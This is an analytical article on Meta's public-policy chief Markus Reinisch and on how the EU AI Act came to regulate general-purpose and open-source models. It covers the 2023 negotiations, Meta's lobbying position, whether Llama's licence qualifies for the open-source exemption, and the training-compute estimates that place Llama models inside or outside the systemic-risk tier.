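# Markus Reinisch on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose and open-source models

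## Who Markus Reinisch is and what the dispute was about

Markus Reinisch is Meta's vice president for public policy in Europe. He held that post throughout the negotiation of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the EU adopted in 2024 after three years of talks. In the autumn of 2023, the talks stalled over whether the law should put duties on the companies that build large, versatile AI models or only on those who put such models to risky uses. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a stake in the answer because it develops the Llama family of AI models. It also had a stake in how the law would treat models that companies give away, because it offers Llama for download.

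### A company's voice in Europe

Reinisch joined Meta, then called Facebook, in March 2018, according to a biography from the American Council on Germany. He covered Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and had the same title when he spoke at a conference in Denmark in 2022, according to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Markus Reinisch*. A more recent speaker's biography, 5G Italy's *Markus Reinisch*, lists Europe and "Global Economic Policy" in his title, because he has also overseen Meta's economic policy strategy since 2022. Before Meta, he was global public policy director at Vodafone, and earlier he held policy posts at Colt, Orange and Deloitte Consulting. Telecoms is heavily regulated, so he has spent most of his career dealing with regulators.

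5G Italy says the job covers the "regional public policy strategy and key relationships with senior policy stakeholders". This is lobbying, in the broad sense. Someone in such a post helps decide what the company will ask for when a draft law appears, then makes the case to commissioners, ministers, members of the European Parliament and their staff.

Reinisch speaks publicly for Meta. In a Brussels speech that Meta published in April 2026, *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?*, he called Meta "the company I represent". He began one sentence, on Europe's wish for digital independence, with "Personally", which suggests that the rest of the speech gave the company's position. His public statements are therefore good evidence of Meta's position on the day he made them, but rather poor evidence of his private opinions. A Meta paper without his name on it is evidence of what Meta argued, but it would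 be a mistake to attribute its statements to him.

Reinisch's signed record consists of two texts, both from 2026. The first is the speech he gave on 24 March to open a symposium hosted by Meta, whose guests included the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder. The second dates from July. Neither deals with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the one rule that the March speech criticises in detail concerns replaceable batteries in smart glasses. After the Act's adoption but before these texts, Reinisch was scheduled to speak at a conference in Paris. Adopt AI's *From Regulation to Realization* (2025), an entry in the programme for 25 November 2025, lists a fifteen-minute talk by him on the main stage of the Grand Palais about how Europe could "compete and win" in AI. Organisers write programmes in advance, so the entry is evidence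 of his subject but not of his argument.

No article, interview or speech by Reinisch on the model rules has been found from the months in 2023 when the EU's institutions fought over them. There may be more in his LinkedIn posts, or in the registers where the Commission and members of the Parliament log their meetings with lobbyists. But a register entry would at best show that he attended a meeting, and would seldom show what he asked for.

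When Meta did speak publicly about the Act, the speaker was usually someone else:

- Joëlle Pineau, then vice president of AI research, gave the interview behind Table.Briefings' *Meta criticizes unclear AI legislation in Europe* (2024) and raised the possibility that Meta might stop offering products in Europe.
- Chris Yiu, a public policy director, told an audience in Stockholm in February 2025 that regulation had delayed Meta's smart glasses in Europe, as Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.
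- Ania Helseth, in a conversation that the law firm Hogan Lovells published, called the Act "a little bit outdated" already.
- Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Nick Clegg as head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. He did it in a LinkedIn post, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes.

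Other positions are not attributed to any individual. Meta (2026) responded in the company's name only to a Commission consultation on digital regulation on 11 March 2026, thirteen days before Reinisch's speech. Given his job, Reinisch may well have seen the response, but that is a guess.

### A law about uses meets a model without one

In the EU, the Commission drafts laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each amend the draft, and both must accept the same final text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product safety law, with stricter obligations for more dangerous uses. The proposal banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classed a longer list as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Anyone selling a high-risk system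 would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it and make human oversight possible. Chatbots would have to make clear that they were machines. Nearly all other uses would carry no new obligations.

So the same technique could fall into different tiers. A program that sorts CVs is high-risk and one that sorts holiday photos is not, even if their code is much the same. This approach works as long as a system has a purpose to look up on the list.

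Large language models have no single intended purpose. The same model can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants. The Commission's proposal, published nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, contained no provisions for models of this kind. In 2023 the negotiators called them foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, quote a Council definition of a foundation model as a large model trained on a large amount of data and able to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing.

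The Council had started on the problem before ChatGPT. Its presidency passes from one country to the next every six months, and Kohn and van Neerven, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe how each presidency went further than the last. In 2021, Slovenia added an article that left general-purpose AI itself outside the law and imposed duties only when it was sold or used for a regulated application. France then proposed certain obligations for general-purpose systems that might be used in a high-risk way. The Czech presidency wanted those systems to meet all the obligations of high-risk AI. In all three versions, the obligations still depended on how a system was used or might be used.

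The Parliament broke with that in June 2023 by adding Article 28b to its version of the Act. The article set duties for the developer of any foundation model, whatever risk category the eventual use fell into. Developers would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, vet their data sources, write documentation for the companies building on the model, and register it in an EU database. The article also covered models under free and open-source licences. The Parliament exempted other open-source AI components from much of the law but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption.

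### Who would carry the duties

The Act divides responsibility between roles, two of which are central to the dispute. A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system in its own professional activity. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for screening applicants on top of Llama, and a supermarket chain buys it. Meta is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the supermarket is the deployer. Under the 2021 proposal, the software firm would have carried most of the burden and Meta almost none. Article 28b would have shifted part of it to Meta.

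Llama complicates this because Meta releases the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training until the output is good. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on its own servers, and customers sent requests over the internet. Meta published Llama 2's weights in July 2023, a month after the Parliament's vote, in what is usually called an open-weights release. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a new task or remove its safeguards, generally without Meta knowing.

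Meta calls Llama open source, which is a stronger claim. Llama 2's licence prohibited a list of uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (2025) that the Llama licence does not conform to the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software licences. By then, the Act had given the open-source label legal consequences.

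A company can watch for misuse and cut off a customer when it runs its model on its own servers, but not when others run the model from released weights. A duty to control risks after release is therefore harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI, and Meta may be unable to meet it. But dropping the duty has a drawback for the software firm in the example, which must still vouch for a high-risk product built around a model it did not train and may know little about.

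### The autumn of 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law in a trilogue, a negotiation behind closed doors. Outsiders know about this one mainly from leaked drafts and from reporters who follow such talks.

After a session on 24 October, a compromise seemed close. The idea was to regulate in tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Parliament gave up its demand that the same rules apply to all of them. Spain, which now held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. As Kohn and van Neerven describe it, every provider would document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also register them, assess their systemic risks (the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models) and submit to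 audits. The two sides still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

The draft was bad for Meta in two ways. The upper tier would have affected mostly the leading non-European developers. Spain also proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models, as Mangin reported in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

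The compromise then collapsed, and American companies do not seem to have been the cause. On 9 November, in a technical committee of the Council, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven attribute the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared falling further behind their American and Chinese competitors. They mention Meta only as one of the American firms that were far ahead.

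A lobbyist might well have said that month, "I find this the oddest part of the story," because the tiers would have spared most European developers the heavier duties.

(Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read: "The objection is odd at first sight, because the tiers would have spared most European developers the heavier duties.")

The three governments also argued, as a matter of principle, that the Act was supposed to grade the risk of uses and that separate rules for models would be, in the phrase Kohn and van Neerven report, a "regulation within regulation". Meta had set out its own view on separate rules for models in a position paper in September. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct instead of facing binding duties.

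On 19 November, the Commission tried to rescue the talks with a text that kept the tiers but softened their requirements. Providers would describe their models in short standard documents called model cards. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by computing power, would face extra monitoring. Codes of practice would spell out the details, and the text did not mention sanctions.

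Eight days later the two sides still had not agreed. According to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency now said it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code if it came with some binding duties. They wanted to require model developers to give downstream companies the technical information needed to comply, and to make testing and cybersecurity mandatory for models with systemic risk.

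That day, Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry, while six industry associations complained to the negotiators about unclear definitions and extra copyright requirements and asked for "a process of co-regulation". Meta is a member of one of those associations, CCIA. An association's letter is a compromise among its members, so this one is better evidence of Meta's general interests than of its exact demands.

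The last trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with a political agreement. The Parliament got binding duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The code remained as a way for providers to show that they meet those duties, a much smaller role than France, Germany and Italy had asked for. Open-source models got a partial exemption.

The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024. The Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), a letter to the Commission, credits the Parliament with adding the open-source exemption to the Commission's draft. This is correct for AI systems in general, but the Parliament's June 2023 text ruled out such an exemption for the models themselves. Negotiators agreed to relief for models only in the final talks.

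## Should the law regulate models or their uses?

In September 2023, during the trilogue, Meta circulated a position paper on the Parliament's rules for foundation models. *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's account of that year's lobbying, made the paper public. The Brussels group, which campaigns against corporate influence, obtained tech companies' papers from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests and published them. Reinisch led Meta's European policy at the time, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention him, so the paper can be attributed only to Meta.

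Meta wrote that foundation models are "not inherently risky". In its view, the risk depends on the context in which somebody deploys a model, so the Act should stick to high-risk uses and drop the separate duties in the Parliament's Article 28b. Meta also opposed two disclosures that the Parliament wanted, calling the Act "not the right place to regulate copyright" and objecting to reporting on models' environmental impact.

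Other American companies took similar positions, though not always such strong ones. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", but by October it accepted duties for the most capable models, as long as all others were exempt. Google wanted duties only for the most capable models, and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses.

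### A fallback for open models

Meta also asked that, if the duties were kept, models under open-source "or similarly permissive" licences should get special treatment, provided they met a list of conditions.

Meta needed the words "similarly permissive" because its restrictions keep Llama 2's licence outside the usual definition of open source. In its 2025 letter to the Commission, the Open Source Initiative also objected that Meta bars people from using Llama to train other AI systems, and concluded that the models are open only "until a business wants to compete with them". If the special treatment had covered only strictly open-source licences, Meta would have had to loosen its licence or do without. With the broader wording, Meta could hope to qualify while keeping its restrictions.

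One of the conditions appears to be modelled on Llama's licence. It requires a licence to let people use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of and make modifications to the model. The Llama 2 licence, which Meta had published in July, grants permission with the same verbs in the same order. Llama would therefore have met this condition easily, though the match is weak evidence that this was deliberate, because company lawyers often reuse clauses.

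Like Meta, the Mozilla Foundation (the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser) asked for a looser category. Its paper *The AI Act and Foundation Models* recommended proportionate duties for open source and "other permissive licenses". Mozilla disagreed with Meta about nearly everything else. It held that foundation models carry inherent risks, and that a developer should not be able to avoid responsibility with "a boilerplate legal disclaimer" against high-risk use.

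### The argument in four premises

Below is a partial reconstruction of Meta's case. The first premise and the conclusion are Meta's. The other three premises fill in what the conclusion needs and are based on arguments that companies and open-source developers made at the time.

1. A foundation model is not risky in itself. Risk arises when someone deploys it in a particular context.
2. Whoever chooses the context is best placed to control the risk. (Reconstructed.)
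3. Duties on the model's provider are costly, and they apply even if nearly all the model's uses are harmless. (Reconstructed.)
4. Open releases suffer most, because the provider cannot watch or limit what people do with a model they have downloaded, and often earns nothing from them. (Reconstructed.)

The law should therefore regulate uses. If it regulates models anyway, it should treat open ones differently.

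### Where the risk arises

There is plainly some truth in the first premise, since the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The newsletter article *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* argues that limiting the inherent risk of AI models makes about as much sense as limiting that of electric motors, which would leave us with useless motors. Google likened the proposed tier for advanced models to checking the details of a car's production when one should be running crash tests.

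A model's risk is also hard to measure without reference to a use. The negotiators ended up counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that this count may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

But most harms require both a flaw or dangerous ability in the model and a setting where it can do damage, so the importance of the setting doesn't make the model irrelevant. If Llama had learned to mark down women's CVs, every screening tool built on it would start out with the same bias, and a thousand software firms would each have to discover it. Security weaknesses in a model spread to the products built on it in the same way.

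The comparison with motors also leaves out deliberate misuse. A use-based law works on firms that market a product for a listed purpose. Rules for deployers won't stop someone who wants a model's help with writing malware, because he will ignore them, and the developer may be the only law-abiding party in the chain.

Another argument for the premise was that the law regulates no other product at the level of the model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, disputes this in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argues that models are products too, because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them. That argument is weaker for Llama, which Meta gives away, although the Act counts a free release as placing a model on the market.

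### Who can control it

In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes an open letter to the German government that he signed with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that "only the providers of foundation models" can fully address the models' inherent risks, because only they know the training data and how the safeguards work.

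Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), gives the economic version of this argument in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), published two days after the December deal. He relies on the standard law-and-economics idea of the least-cost avoider, under which the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a fix costs the developer €1 million, while each of a thousand downstream firms could work around the problem for €10,000. Leaving it to those firms costs €10 million, and some of them will do it badly.

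The same principle works against Hacker in other cases. Meta cannot know that a supermarket chain has started rejecting applicants on the tool's advice without anyone reading their CVs, and the chain could fix that in an afternoon. So the principle supports some rules for models and others for their uses. Teichmann reaches a similar conclusion in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law article from June 2026. He would divide duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and give model developers the safety work that has to happen upstream.

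Meta's conduct in 2023 fits that division better than its position paper does. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes at some length its safety work as the developer of Llama. Meta can do such work voluntarily and oppose a legal duty to do it without being hypocritical. But by doing the work, Meta conceded that the developer has safety work to do before anyone has chosen a use.

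A firm that downloads an open-weight model such as Llama can test it from the inside and retrain it, which a customer of a closed model usually cannot do. That is a fair reply to the letter, since the developer no longer has all the control. But the firm still lacks the training data. The Open Source Initiative complained in 2025 that companies such as Meta withhold information about that data, making it "extremely challenging" for those who build on the models, especially small firms, to assess risks such as bias. Meta was asking for the legal duties to fall on people who knew less about the model than it did.

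### What the duties cost

Hacker responded to the complaint about cost by citing a study by the Future Society, a policy nonprofit, which put the expected cost of compliance at roughly 1% of total development costs. The estimate is for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a class below GPT-4 in which he placed the ChatGPT and Bard of the day. For a model that cost €50 million to develop, compliance would cost €500,000. He thought everyone could afford this, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

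The figure is limited evidence because it is a forecast made before the final text existed, and it is a share of a large budget. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a lab that spends a hundredth as much on its model will pay a larger share of its budget. An explainer from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute separates the duties that small labs could probably meet, such as documentation, from those that might be expensive for them, such as running a quality management system.

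Another argument concerns competition. Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, warns in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that imposing full duties on every provider, large or small, would entrench the leading firms. In a related argument, Stability AI, a start-up known for its open image generator, argues in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that uniform duties would stifle grassroots work and that the law should concentrate on commercial releases.

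These are good arguments for lighter duties on small developers, but they give little support for lighter duties on Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, which could easily pay 1%. Meta can at most argue that small firms benefit from Llama and would suffer if the rules led it to stop releasing models in Europe.

### Whether open releases deserve relief

Both sides accept that the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, and that users may add untested abilities or weaken the safeguards even by accident. The fourth premise starts from these points.

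In Meta's view, this makes duties on open releases unfair. Hacker draws the opposite conclusion. Since users can easily remove the safety layers of a model they have downloaded, he would ban the open release of "quite highly-performing" models, and gives 10^23 FLOP as an example threshold. Companies would have to keep such models on their own servers. A ban at that level would have covered the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Hacker also suggests minimum standards for open models at 10^24 FLOP, but his ban would leave no open models of that size to regulate.

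Google DeepMind staff, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in September 2023, were more moderate. They accepted that wider access spreads the benefits of AI but said it also creates more "possible vectors for harm", and they thought open models needed their own regulatory approach. Their employer, however, sells access to closed models.

Meta's best reply is that outsiders can scrutinise open models. In a submission to an American government agency, summarised by the news site The Decoder, the company argued that closed models often only look secure, because outsiders cannot find their flaws. It added that when someone breaks into a closed model, only the developer has the information needed to limit the damage. Openness does help outsiders find flaws, which is a real advantage, but it helps less with fixing them. A developer that publishes a corrected model cannot make anyone stop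 using the old one, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep using it.

Openness makes it harder to meet duties that apply after a model's release, but not those that apply before it. Testing a model in advance and documenting its limits are no harder for Meta than for OpenAI, and a developer that can't recall a flawed model has more reason to test it carefully. So the fourth premise supports relief from some duties, but not the general exemption for models that Meta wanted.

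### Open-source developers who accepted duties

On 26 July 2023, two months before Meta's paper, six organisations published a joint position on the same article. They were the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, Creative Commons and the advocacy group Open Future. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the joint position as an attempt to balance safeguards against the value of open development.

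The coalition shared some of Meta's worries. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that the Parliament's text could impede people who merely put components in a public repository. But it also says that openness should not make the use of AI "fully exempt", and that open-source AI can put harmful uses within reach of more people. Meta wanted to delete Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models. The last of the coalition's five suggestions, in the copy published by EleutherAI, was to keep those duties and make them proportional, with different treatment for different uses and ways of developing a model.

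This is awkward for Meta, because several of the signatories have far less money and would have felt the burden sooner. Their position was also closer to where the talks were heading. At the trilogue session of 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested a two-tier solution, with good practice for foundation models in general and extra duties, such as outside audits, for some. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) notes the resemblance to the coalition's proposal. On 1 December, the research centre Stanford CRFM (2023) proposed transparency for all foundation models and stricter duties for the ones with the greatest impact.

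### What the lobbying figures can show

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its suggested changes to the Act. The document had four columns, like the one the negotiators were using. Three reproduced the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and only the fourth contained Meta's suggestions, so it is an overstatement to call the document 134 pages of amendments, as people often do. Meta still suggested and justified changes to dozens of articles and sub-articles, which a small charity could hardly have done.

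The group also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (just under 87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry, compared with 56% from 2019 to 2022.

That is good evidence of unequal access but much weaker evidence of influence, especially by Meta. The group gives no count for Meta, and names Google and Microsoft among the companies that met members of the Parliament most often. "Industry" also includes firms that build on other companies' models, which have good reason to want duties on the developers. The account came out before the December deal, and its claim that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models was premature, given what the negotiators then agreed.

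### What Meta got in December

The negotiators rejected Meta's main request by keeping binding duties for models, but the duties were light. A Council of the EU note on one of the compromise texts had described "only very limited obligations", and Hacker called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" because they covered only transparency and copyright. He had wanted cybersecurity and safety testing for every model.

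Meta did better with its fallback. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier need not draw up technical documentation or information for downstream firms. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, so Meta lost on copyright. Open models in the systemic-risk tier are not exempt, but that tier began at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and Llama 2 had used less than a tenth of that. Hacker knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others above the threshold.

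The exemption omits the phrase "or similarly permissive". It requires a "free and open-source licence" that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. To benefit, Meta would have to show that Llama's licence meets this requirement despite its restrictions.

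## What the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk tier mean for Llama

The Act has two open-source exemptions. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or fall under the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots. Article 53(2) covers general-purpose models and removes only some of the provider's duties. Llama is a model, so Meta has to rely on Article 53(2). A software firm that builds a CV-screening tool on Llama is not exempt under Article 2(12), even if it gives the tool away, because such a tool is high-risk.

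Meta can benefit from Article 53(2) only if a model's licence counts as free and open-source and the model does not pose systemic risk. On the Commission's reading of the Act, Llama's licence does not count as free and open-source. The largest Llama model also exceeds the computing threshold for systemic risk.

### What the exemption is worth

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
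|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| An authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | No | No | Yes |
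| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

The exemption assumes that an open release is already transparent. Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as transparent if its provider publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. But published weights reveal little about the training data or how the provider handled copyright, so under recital 104 open-source providers still have the two duties on those subjects.

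The exemption may save a volunteer project a considerable amount, but it saves Meta little. Meta already publishes model cards, and its European headquarters are in Dublin, so it can easily find a representative. The expensive duties are those for systemic risk, and no licence removes them. The exemption matters more to the software firm, because the provider of an exempt model doesn't have to give it any information.

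### Llama's licence against the definition

The Act does not list acceptable licences. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it would judge them. A licence fails if it withholds any of the four rights of access, use, modification and distribution. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds", such as extra licensing above a certain number of monthly active users.

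The Commission does not name a company, but its example describes Llama's licence almost exactly. The 700-million-user clause in Llama 2's licence also appears in Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4.

Under the clause, Meta counts users in the month before it releases a given version, so a start-up that builds on Llama 4 and passes 700 million users two years later does not need a new licence for Llama 4. In practice the clause affects only a handful of very large companies, but the Commission makes no exception for a threshold that affects so few.

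The acceptable-use policy is a closer call. The Commission generally lets a licence restrict use only to secure attribution and to keep copies under the same or comparable terms. It also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single anyone out unfairly. A ban on building weapons would presumably qualify. Meta also forbids users of Llama 4 to generate fake reviews or to present the model's output as human-made. These bans are reasonable, but it is doubtful that every fake review poses a significant risk of that kind.

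The same policy also withholds the licence's rights in multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the exclusion applies to them. According to The Decoder, Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act. The Commission understands access as a right of "anyone interested", and it allows identity checks only if they do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. The Llama 4 licence is therefore very unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption.

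Meta could take the matter to court, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. It could point out that the older text-only Llama models give practically everyone all four rights. But under recital 102 people must be able to exercise these rights "freely", and the conditions it accepts are crediting the developer and redistributing under comparable terms. A 700-million-user limit is neither, so the Commission probably has the stronger argument.

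### The dispute over the label

On 10 April 2025, three months before the guidelines, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen received a letter from 31 members of the European Parliament about "mislabelling" of open-source AI. The complaints about Llama attributed above to the Open Source Initiative come from this letter, which the Initiative hosts but did not write. The signatories included 18 Social Democrats, five Greens and two members of the centre-right European People's Party, one of them Axel Voss, although CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI* describes them as 30 progressives. Brando Benifei, who had co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, also signed.

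The members were careless with both of their examples. They objected to the ban on using Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had dropped it with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and now asks developers to include "Llama" in the names of the resulting models. They also wrote that anyone who develops "a highly successful AI system based on Llama" must negotiate a special licence, but they overlooked the date on which Meta counts users. Their main point still holds, because a licence with a user limit treats some users differently from others.

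They asked the Commission to clarify that such models are not open source under the Act. The guidelines gave them what they wanted on user limits, but this doesn't prove that the letter caused it, since the Commission also ran a public consultation that spring. The members got less on training data, because a provider can qualify for the exemption without publishing more than the summary required of every provider.

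Willison found it credible that Meta keeps calling Llama "open source" partly because the Act rewards "open source" models without requiring them to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. He stressed that he was not a lawyer, and he had used a language model to search the text. He later added an objection from the analyst Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta had been stretching the term since at least 2017, when it attached a custom licence to its React software. Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, when the Parliament's text expressly denied foundation models an exemption. The Act therefore can't be why Meta adopted the label, though it may have given Meta a reason to keep it.

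When the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, a Meta spokesperson defended the company's use of the term, telling The Verge that there was no single definition and that older ones did not fit today's models. This is a fair point about training data, on which open-source developers themselves disagree. It does not justify the user limit, which would be just as out of place in an ordinary software licence. Meta has also used the term inconsistently. Euronews, in a report excerpted in the Open Source Initiative's *Euro News*, wrote that Meta called Llama 4 "open weight" after such criticism. By August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg was again arguing for American "open-source AI" in an essay, as Fortune (2026) reported. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which is a reason to release weights but has little bearing on what to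 call the licence.

### How much computation is too much

A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

For a standard language model, the European Commission accepts the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, which is six operations per parameter per training token. Roughly two of the six go into making a prediction and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameters. The Llama 4 models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it makes sense to count only the active parameters in the formula. AI CERTs, a certification company, reported the Llama 4 token counts used below.

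| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 also gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta released that model in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force. Training it took about 45 times as much computation as Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter model in the same release, Llama 3.1, was trained on about as many tokens but stays below the threshold, at roughly 6.6 × 10^24.

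The Llama 4 estimates are less secure. The Commission also accepts a calculation from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. AI CERTs reports Meta's total for Scout and Maverick together as 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In its worked example, the Commission assumes 989 trillion operations per second for this chip and 50% utilisation. With those values, the two models together used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing this in proportion to their training tokens gives Scout about 8.5 × 10^24, twice the estimate in the table and not far below the threshold. The 50% may well be too high for this kind of model.

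Meta trained Scout and Maverick partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, in this case an unreleased model called Behemoth. The guidelines don't require a provider to count the computation used to train the larger model. A company can therefore use far more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model it keeps to itself, then release a capable smaller one that isn't presumed to pose a systemic risk. The Commission can still designate the smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it then has to make the case itself.

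### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not have high-impact capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details of the model's size, data and training methods. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

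In the European Commission's view, a model still poses systemic risks even after its provider has reduced them, and the provider has to keep managing them. Meta therefore cannot rely on what might otherwise be its most natural defence, that it tests its models carefully before release.

Meta could argue more convincingly from the model's age. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and expects that standard to rise. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models in 2024 but is far behind them in late 2026. However, its training used almost four times the threshold amount of compute, and the Commission takes the size of the excess into account. Meta would have a decent case, and if it succeeded, the model would be free of the systemic-risk duties. The model still wouldn't qualify for the open-source exemption, because its licence would keep the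 user limit.

### What falls on a company that fine-tunes Llama

Llama appeals to businesses mainly because they can fine-tune it, meaning retrain it on their own data. If fine-tuning always made a company the provider of a new general-purpose model, few would do it. The Commission therefore treats the company as a provider only if its changes are significant, which as a guide means that they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

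Computation grows in proportion to tokens, so a third of the original training computation for Llama 3.1 405B means retraining the whole model on about 5.2 trillion tokens. A software firm that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements is below that threshold by a factor of about 5,000. The firm therefore has no duties for the model, though it has all the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

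If a company did exceed the threshold, its duties for the model would cover only its own changes and would include documenting the new data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the systemic-risk duties as well. When a company doesn't know how much computation the original used and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original carried systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it didn't.

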